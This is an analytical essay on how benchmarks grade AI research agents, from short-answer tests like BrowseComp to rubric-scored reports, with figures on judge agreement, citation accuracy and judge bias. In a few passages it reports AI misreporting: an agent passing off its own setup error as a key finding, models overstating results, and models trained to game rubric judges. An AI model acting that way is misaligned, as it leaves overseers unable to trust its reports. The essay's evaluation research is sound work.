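Academic peer review does no better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recount an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second time. Those two figures fit together if each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.33:

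(0.75 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

The FRAMES judge and the human graders agreed far more closely, with a kappa of 0.889. If experts agree so much less about which research is good, some of what we call judgement may be taste, and leaving it out of a benchmark would matter less than it seems to.

This limits the premise but doesn't refute it. Most submissions to a leading conference are serious attempts by trained people, so the committees were mainly trying to separate good papers from slightly better ones. Judges would probably agree more often if the work varied more in quality. Few councils, for example, would prefer the first congestion report to the second.

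### What the final answer leaves out

GAIA does not grade the path to an answer, but Mialon and colleagues suggest that people or models could do so in future. They expect this to be fairly convenient, since the questions rarely require expert knowledge and the grader would already have the answer.

An invented example shows how much the research path can matter. A question asks how many years after its founding a library admitted its first woman member. The library opened in 1848 and admitted her in 1871, so the reference answer is 23. The library's minutes record both dates, but an unreliable local history website gives every date two years late, so an agent that relied on the website would also answer 23.

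| Agent | Founding date | First woman member | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the website for both dates | 1850 | 1873 | 23 | 1 |
| Uses the minutes, then the website | 1848 | 1873 | 25 | 0 |
| Uses the minutes for both dates | 1848 | 1871 | 23 | 1 |

The agent that relied entirely on the bad website gets full marks because its two errors cancel out, while the agent that found better evidence for one of the dates gets none. Someone writing the library's history would want to know which agent had used the minutes, but the first and last agents get the same score.

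Errors rarely cancel this neatly, and over a thousand questions an agent that trusts bad websites will usually lose points. A final-answer score therefore partly measures how well an agent weighs sources, but it measures other kinds of judgement much less. The agent has little framing to do because the benchmark supplies the question, and it submits only one item, so it doesn't have to decide what a report should include. Any doubt it expresses has no effect on its accuracy score, although a separate calibration score can capture some of it.

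Citations give a partial view of the evidence behind an answer. Chen and colleagues told the agents in their BrowseComp-Plus tests to cite their sources, then compared the citations with the evidence documents that annotators had labelled for each question. Citation precision is the share of an agent's citations that point to labelled evidence, and citation recall is the share of the labelled evidence that the agent cites. These are the results with the better retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

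| Model | Accuracy | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 91.8% | 56.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 42.9% | 60.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.8% | 52.4% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
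| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 20.0% | 6.6% |

GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, but about one in six of its citations pointed to a document outside the labelled evidence. o3 was less accurate but cited more precisely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was eight points lower than Claude Sonnet 4's, but its citation precision was more than 12 points higher.

A document without a label may still support a claim, and an agent doesn't have to cite two pages that contain the same fact, so 100% recall isn't necessarily the goal. The averages also include wrong answers, which presumably have worse citations, so the averages don't show how often an agent reached a right answer from bad evidence.

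In the table, accuracy seems to be a good guide to which of two models cites better when their accuracy scores are far apart, as with GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, but a poor one when the scores are similar. Across all nine models, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with citation precision and about the same with citation recall. Most of this comes from GPT-5 and o3 at the top and Qwen3-32B at the bottom. Among the six models in between, both correlations are close to zero, though six models are too few to settle the matter.

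Perhaps the best reply to this premise is that benchmark developers can fix much of the problem while keeping closed-ended questions. Chen and colleagues added citation measures to existing BrowseComp questions, and a grader can apply a rubric, or list of criteria, to the whole response. The premise is therefore mainly an objection to grading only the final answer.

Asking users which response they prefer is a less promising fix. In a sample of about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues found that responses with more supporting citations tended to win more votes, but so did responses with more irrelevant citations, by almost the same amount (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). These are only correlations, but they suggest that many users count citations without opening them.

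### Models on Epoch's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output by the standards it applies to its employees.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. The criteria the models missed may also be the harder ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

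In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra's BrowseComp score shows that it is extremely good at finding facts that someone else has specified, but in this case it had the facts and misjudged what they showed.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

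That 17-point gap is some of the better evidence that benchmark scores don't carry over reliably, because the benchmarks could not separate the two models. But Epoch's index covers much more than short-answer search, so the gap is only indirect evidence about BrowseComp. The tasks are also few and all come from one organisation.

The fact that no model passed is less informative than it sounds. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the set will always consist of tasks they can't. Anthropic's model also improved by 17 points in about a month, if the October and November results are comparable, so whatever it lacked in October wasn't permanently out of reach.

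### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, gave each question to an agent, and asked authors from the original papers to review what it produced. The agent couldn't look up the original findings because they weren't public.

One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when new data in a table differs too much from a model's usual data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

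The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results came in, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The only obstacle the agents failed to overcome was a bug in the scaffold.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their criticisms and the agents' logs match the four kinds of judgement quite closely:

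| Judgement | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Framing the question | Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, usually after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data |
| Weighing sources | Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of three AI reviewing tools |
| Selecting what matters | One reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" |
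| Stating doubt | One paper concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work, while the other had so many caveats that they obscured the findings |

Each agent could send its draft to a second copy of the model for review. This reviewer raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor ones, and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

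The agents did some things well. The reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled those the human teams started with. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and one agent caught a statistical error that had appeared to overturn its main finding.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A third run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold failed in much the same way, so the result probably isn't specific to one model or its software. Other AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one at a major language-processing conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that succeed.

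Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both do very well on BrowseComp, so being very good at finding short answers isn't enough to do research of this kind, though BrowseComp's makers never suggested that it was. To decide whether the benchmark is a useful guide, you would need to know whether agents with higher BrowseComp scores tend to write better papers, and the study doesn't show this.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, though their BrowseComp scores are only three points apart. Both models overstated their results. With only one task and two models, the difference in gains could easily be luck.

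### Does practice on short answers help with reports?

Training is another way to study transfer. Developers often train research agents by giving them questions, grading the answers and reinforcing the behaviour that led to good ones. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues write that existing methods for creating such questions in a simulated search environment mostly produce short-answer questions about particular people, places or things, an approach they think doesn't readily extend to research tasks in other domains.

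They therefore built training environments for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and trained a small model in them one after another. Its average score on ten benchmarks kept rising, and it improved on some benchmarks outside its training domains. The finished model scored 44.6% on BrowseComp and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research, a set of scientific research tasks.

This is evidence against a strong version of the premise, since at least some research skills transfer between domains. But the later gains came from adding new kinds of task. To measure how much practice on short answers improves reports, the researchers would have to train a model on short answers alone and compare its reports from before and after training.

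A simpler test would be to score many agents on both BrowseComp and a set of long reports, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. Ten agents would be too few, because an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is consistent with almost no relationship or a very close one.

The correlation would also depend on which agents were tested. If half were weak models from 2024 and half were leading models from 2026, it would probably be high simply because newer models are better at nearly everything. The citation results above had the same problem. Someone choosing between two agents that both score about 90% on BrowseComp would want to know the correlation among agents at that level, which is likely to be much lower.

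### The programming-contest defence

BrowseComp doesn't test long responses or broad queries, as Weights & Biases note in their summary. The BrowseComp paper answers this kind of criticism by comparing the benchmark to programming contests, which are also incomplete but useful tests.

The comparison with programming contests is a good one in several ways. A contest problem has a precise statement and a clear verdict, and solving a hard one takes skill. Success doesn't show whether the contestant can work out what a customer needs or write code that colleagues can maintain, but an employer should still take it into account.

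Finding hard facts is also part of research. The best evidence on congestion charging might be an evaluation deep in another council's archive, and an agent that gives up after three searches will miss it. People aren't very good at this kind of search. When human trainers attempted 1,255 BrowseComp questions, they solved 29% within two hours, and 86% of those answers matched the key. An agent that gets 90% of such questions right can be a great help to a researcher, even if the researcher has to supply all the judgement.

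A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Good framing and careful caveats can't make up for a failure to find facts, whereas a high score removes only one of the reasons to distrust an agent's reports.

The comparison with programming contests is weaker where it depends on how people learn. A person who wins these contests has usually picked up many other programming skills, which is partly why employers find the results useful. But a developer can train a model on thousands of contest-like questions without teaching it much else. OpenAI trained Deep Research, the first agent to do well on BrowseComp, specifically for tasks like BrowseComp's. The more developers train for this kind of question, the less a high score is likely to indicate about a model's other abilities.

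Still, the alternatives take a lot of effort. Mialon and colleagues chose short answers partly because human grading becomes impractical as the work gets longer and more complex, and because a model grading other models may not be able to judge one stronger than itself. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on each question and days of reviewing to judge two papers. A BrowseComp run produces 1,266 verdicts, enough to detect a difference of a few points between two agents.

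## Grading reports and lists that have no single correct answer

Grading longer answers requires more judgment than grading short ones, and how much more depends on the method. Checking a list item by item against a key is close to exact matching, while deciding which of two reports is better leaves almost everything to the grader.

### Lists scored item by item

Some questions have many correct answers, and a good response has to include all of them. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 questions, mostly of this kind. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023.

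Precision is the share of the submitted items that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent submitted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 equals twice the number of correct items submitted, divided by the combined length of the agent's list and the key. If the key has ten countries, and an agent finds eight of them and adds two wrong ones, its precision and recall are both 8 ÷ 10. Its F1 is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, whereas exact matching would give it zero.

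| Submitted list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 right, 0 wrong | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| 10 right, 2 wrong | 83% | 100% | 91% |
| 10 right, 10 wrong | 50% | 100% | 67% |

Adding an item to a list raises the expected F1 whenever the item's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 80% therefore gains on average by adding a country that has a 45% chance of being right, even though it is more likely to be wrong. Gupta and colleagues write that F1 strictly penalizes agents that pad their lists with guesses, but that is true only of guesses below this threshold.

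Average F1 doesn't show how often a system returns a perfect list, so it helps to report that share as well. In DeepSearchQA's launch results, Gemini Deep Research had an average F1 of 81.9% but gave a perfect answer to only 66.1% of the questions. On another 10.3%, it found every correct item but also included at least one wrong one. The choice of measure can also change which of two systems ranks higher. GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on perfect answers, 59.4% to 56.6%, but lost on F1, 73.2% to 76.9%.

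A model judge matches the names in the agent's list to those in the answer key, which is about as hard as judging a short answer. An incomplete key is a bigger worry, because the grader penalizes every agent that lists a country the question writer missed.

### Tables with thousands of cells

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole tables. One of its 200 tasks is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue of each. The reference table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells.

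The grading software matches the rows of the two tables using a column that identifies each row, here the date, and then compares the cells with a method chosen for each column. Dates must match exactly after they are converted to a standard form, while a model judges the venues because their names vary. A response that isn't one valid table scores zero. Wong and colleagues left specialized deep research products out of their tests because these kept returning long reports with several tables.

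| | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| One person working alone | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

These are 2025 models, and the human figures come from only 20 tasks. The first column is low partly because the tables are large. If errors were independent, an agent that got 99.9% of cells right would produce a perfect concert table only 7% of the time (0.999²⁶⁶⁵ ≈ 0.07).

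The automated verdicts agreed with human ones about 98% of the time. That is very good, but it is partly because Wong and colleagues had already revised any task on which the automated and human scores for a trial response were less than 95% similar.

Both benchmarks test thoroughness much better than GAIA or BrowseComp does. But their requests still specify what belongs in the answer, down to the column headings, so the agent makes few decisions about what matters.

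### Trees of yes-or-no checks

A grader can also work without a list of answers. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 130 tasks, many of whose answers change over time, such as choosing five pieces of furniture from IKEA's website within a budget. Nobody can list the right products in advance, so each task has its own grading script, which checks whether what the agent found meets the task's conditions.

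The script arranges its checks in a tree. Some are critical, meaning that if one fails, everything directly above it fails too. The score of any branch is:

- zero, if any critical check under it fails;
- otherwise, the average of its non-critical checks;
- one, if all its checks are critical and all pass.

In the furniture task, each piece has to meet all its own conditions, and the budget is critical. An agent that gets four pieces right scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and zero if it overspends. On a flat checklist, the agent that overspent would still get most of the marks for an order the user can't afford.

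A language model drafted the scripts, and people corrected them in two stages. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. To check a claim, the script opens the page the agent cited and has o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, decide whether the page supports the claim.

OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest of the ten systems at launch, averaging 54% with a perfect score on 28% of tasks. On a subset of 30 tasks, people averaged 79% and got a perfect score 54% of the time.

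Gou and colleagues report that the judge is right 99% of the time. They had one person redo 720 of its verdicts, and the two disagreed on 35, a raw agreement of 95%. An experienced developer of the scripts reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the person was wrong in 27 of them. Because the review covered only disagreements, it could not find mistakes that the person and the judge had both made. Still, the judge did better than the person, who made almost four times as many identified mistakes.

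### Checking citations

*DeepResearch Bench*, the set of 100 report-writing tasks based on real demand, includes a separate method for grading citations:

1. A model extracts each factual statement from the report, together with the address of the page it cites.
2. It merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page.
3. Software downloads the page.
4. The model decides whether the page supports the statement.

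Citation accuracy is the share of these statements that the cited pages support. The benchmark also counts the supported statements in each report.

| System (2025) | Citation accuracy | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 |

Gemini's reports had more than three times as many supported statements as Perplexity's, but they also had roughly 25 unsupported ones each, compared with three or four for Perplexity. Perplexity's reports would be safer for a reader who doesn't plan to check any citations, though someone who plans to check them all might prefer Gemini's.

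This method catches invented and misread sources, which short-answer grading doesn't check for, but it doesn't test whether a source is reliable. In the earlier example of a town considering a congestion charge, a report could cite the camera company's page for the claim that traffic fell by 20%, and the citation would pass. The method also doesn't check claims without citations.

Developers don't always report DeepResearch Bench's citation scores. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which evaluates a new research agent, includes the benchmark's scores for report quality but not those for citations.

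### Weighted rubrics written by people

A rubric covers more of what makes a report good. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. One person drafted a prompt and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made a final check. This took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt, compared with two for a GAIA question. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

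Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Positive criteria describe things a good response should have, and negative ones describe faults. A weight of 4 or 5, in either direction, marks something that can make or break the response. For each criterion, the judge returns 1 if the response satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

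Here is an invented rubric for the congestion charge. The "history report" opens with a history of road pricing and repeats the camera company's figure, while the "junction report" finds that most queues form at one junction.

| Criterion | Weight | History report | Junction report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends for or against a charge | +5 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares the charge with rebuilding the junction | +4 | 0 | 1 |
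| Uses an independent estimate of the effect on traffic | +3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns that a tram line opened in the same year | +3 | 0 | 1 |
| Says what a scheme costs to run | +2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repeats the camera company's figure as fact | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 3 ÷ 17 = 18% | 16 ÷ 17 = 94% |

If the judge couldn't give partial credit, the junction report would score 88%. The score also depends on the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines one that also gives points for avoiding faults. With that formula, the history report would get 33% and a blank page would get 19%.

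In the launch results, Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's agent 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Nearly half of their failures were on criteria that required either including things an informed person would expect without having to ask or connecting information from several sources. These are close to what short-answer benchmarks leave out, so the rubrics seem to measure something new.

Sharma and colleagues tested the judges by comparing their verdicts with those of nine human annotators, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with partial credit. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because there are more ways to disagree about three verdicts than about two. When a language model expanded the wording of the criteria, macro F1 for yes-or-no verdicts fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, which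 suggests that judges may also agree less with humans on benchmarks whose criteria come from a model.

### Criteria written by a model

DeepResearch Bench is one of these. Experts wrote its tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the criteria and then applies them. For each task it decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, and writes weighted criteria under each. It scores the agent's report and a reference report on every criterion, and the final score is

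agent's total ÷ (agent's total + reference's total)

The judge compares each report with a reference because it tended to give uniformly high marks to reports scored alone. A report as good as the reference gets 50%, so a score in the forties isn't poor. At launch, Gemini Deep Research scored 48.9%, OpenAI's agent 47.0% and Perplexity's 42.3%.

Three experts also scored reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks. The table shows how often each grading method agreed with an expert about which of two reports was better.

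| Grading method | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|
| Judge scores the report directly | 58.9% |
| No reference report | 66.6% |
| Same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| No weights | 71.1% |
| Full method | 71.3% |
| Another expert | 68.4% |

Having criteria clearly helps. The weights make almost no difference, which is a little surprising given how much effort benchmark makers put into them.

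The judge, the reference reports and the top-ranked agent all came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharma and colleagues criticize this kind of setup as circular, and it seems hard to defend when two agents score less than two points apart.

### Newer benchmarks

Researchers still use both DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics, but not always with the original judge. For example, *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to score DeepResearch Bench, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's launch results.

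The newer benchmarks mostly take their criteria from texts that experts or volunteers have already written. According to the LongCat report, software extracted DeepResearch Bench II's 9,430 yes-or-no criteria from experts' investigative articles, and people then spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. ResearchQA uses survey articles in 75 fields to produce about 21,400 questions with seven or eight criteria each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes DRACO, which grades accuracy, completeness, objectivity and citations in ten fields, and DEER, which combines a list of 101 criteria with checks of individual claims.

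*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest, with 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks. Its software builds a tree of related facts from Wikipedia for each task, and each criterion checks for one link in the tree. Breadth measures how many of the main directions a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows them. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of breadth times depth. A report with 80% breadth and 40% depth would get 57%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 60%.

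The best of 16 agents scored 57.04% in October 2026. It's hard to say how bad that is, because each task has about 306 criteria and a report that met all of them might be worse to read than one that met only half.

A benchmark of management consulting work produced much lower pass rates. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tested three agents on 70 tasks and found 13% to 16% of each agent's reports acceptable. The differences between these rates were not statistically significant. The agent based on o3 had the highest average score and the fewest zeros on individual criteria, while Gemini won the most tasks outright and had the most reports that passed every factual check.

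Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method behind a widely quoted index of models, uses several rules for combining verdicts. For GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long documents, a response gets credit only if it meets every criterion. For AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks, the company compares models in pairs and turns the results into Elo ratings, which show how a model compares with the others but not whether its work is good enough to use.

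### Can a judge grade a stronger model?

Mialon and colleagues doubt that a model can grade one stronger than itself. If they are right, the problem is serious, because people care most about the scores of the strongest systems, and there may be no stronger model to grade them.

Gou and colleagues reply that checking is often easier than finding. A small model can read a shop's page and check whether a wardrobe is within the size limit, even if it could never have found the wardrobe. The DeepResearch Bench results partly support this argument. When used as a judge, o4-mini agreed with experts 70.9% of the time at four cents per report, while the larger o3 agreed 68.1% of the time at 37 cents.

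Some criteria are much harder to check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge, without running the code, whether programs would pass particular tests. Accuracy ranged from 46% for a small Gemma model to 97% for GPT-5. Judging a program this way requires working out what it does, which is a large part of being able to write it.

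The objection therefore applies only to some criteria. A judge can check "States the running cost" just by reading the report, but to check "Draws the right conclusion from the traffic data" it must be able to analyse traffic data, and a weaker judge could easily mark a better analysis wrong.

### How much agreement is enough?

DeepResearch Bench's judge agreed with an expert 71.3% of the time, slightly more often than two experts agreed with each other (68.4%). This is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the experts themselves often disagreed. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which gives a q of about 0.80. A perfect judge would therefore agree with an expert about 80% of the time. The actual judge falls well short of that, and would pick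 the better report about 85% of the time.

That estimate is probably too generous. If the judge and the experts all prefer longer reports, for example, they will agree even when they're wrong.

Experts agree even less about research written entirely by AI. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of such reports and agreed 58% of the time. A GPT-5.5 judge matched the majority on eight of ten pairs, but ten pairs are too few to show how good the judge is.

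Other checks give much higher figures for the same kind of judge. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that people found 97.5% of the judge's verdicts on DeepResearch Bench reasonable. This test is much less strict than the one behind the 71% figure, because people saw the judge's score and explanation before deciding. Someone could easily accept a plausible explanation of why a report deserves 7 out of 10 when they might have given it a 5 themselves.

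Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is, because some agreement is due to chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges it tested. The judges were often consistent from one run to the next while strongly favouring whichever response came first, or whichever came second, so getting the same result again doesn't show that a judge is right.

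### Long answers

Studies from 2023 found that model judges strongly favored long answers, but this bias seems to have mostly gone away. *Reliability without Validity* measured almost none in any of its 21 judges.

Long reports can still score higher because they have more chances to meet each criterion. Sharma and colleagues found fairly weak correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, and some of the extra length was presumably useful. Length gave no clear advantage on Mind2Web 2, where each check concerns something the user asked for. Gemini's answers averaged 3,357 words and scored 45%, while OpenAI's averaged 559 words and scored 54%.

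### Judges that prefer their own work

A model may rate its own output highly because it is biased or because the output is good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse the two. Pombal and colleagues avoided this by looking only at criteria that a response had definitely failed and counting how often each judge marked them as met.

GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own programs as in programs by unrelated models. It made few mistakes overall, so this is a ratio of two small numbers, and harder programs account for part of it. When programs were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges showed little or no clear bias.

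The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They compared each judge's scores with a panel's, after allowing for how strict the judge was in general. GPT-5 added between four and five points to the scores of its own answers, the small Gemma model added almost 11, and Llama 4 Maverick added none. The bias varies a lot between models, so a single correction wouldn't work for all of them. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, DeepSeek's model favoured its own family more than Qwen's model did.

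A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Judges showed the most bias when asked to choose between two responses, and less when given yes-or-no criteria.

GAIA's scoring code does not favour any agent. A four-point bonus for the second-placed agent would reverse the order of the top two in most of the launch results above.

### Training to pass the rubric

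Developers increasingly train models on rubric scores, and a model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training small Qwen models on medical and science questions. One model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria that the model had newly "learned" to satisfy on medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion.

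Using a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train a model on medical questions didn't solve the whole problem. When a panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about one point, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

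The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong, bloated or beside the point.

These were small models answering questions, not agents writing reports, and the judges that preferred the untrained model were also models. But the same imbalance could easily affect research benchmarks, especially those that measure coverage.

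There are partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training. Gou and colleagues keep the grading scripts for 120 of their 130 tasks private, partly so that developers can't train on them.

### Judgement, or many small questions?

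Each criterion in a rubric is a yes-or-no question. For example, "Does the report compare the charge with rebuilding the junction?" is no more open-ended than a question from FRAMES. You could argue that a rubric with 26 criteria only checks 26 short answers instead of one, and doesn't measure judgement.

This is partly right, because whoever wrote the junction criterion had already decided that the junction mattered. But the agent sees only the town's request, not the rubric, and has to work out for itself that the junction is worth looking at, so meeting the criterion is evidence of good framing. BrowseComp can't test this because its questions state all their conditions.

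The rubric measures whether the agent's judgement matches the writer's. If an agent discovered that the queues came from parents driving to one school, and that a bus would solve the problem for a fraction of the cost, its report might be the best of all, but it would get no credit for the discovery unless the writer had thought of it too. *DeepResearch Bench*'s method is better able to reward unexpected findings because it grades "insight", among other things, but the score then depends on a judge that agrees with experts 71% of the time.

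Rubrics are also poor at testing whether a report leaves out irrelevant material. A 60-page report on the congestion charge could mention the junction, the independent estimate, the tram line and the running costs among 80 other considerations, recommend a charge, and never repeat the camera company's figure. It would score 100% on the rubric above, six points more than the junction report. A negative criterion for irrelevant material would help, and ResearchRubrics has some of these. But the judge would then have to decide which of the 80 considerations were irrelevant, and the rubric was supposed to make that kind of decision unnecessary.

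*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) makes a different criticism, that grading only the final report reveals too little about how the agent searched and reasoned. It adds checklists to DeepResearch Bench to make the grading more precise. Checklists can show that a report has the right contents, but not whether the agent chose the independent estimate because it distrusted the camera company or because that page came first in the search results.
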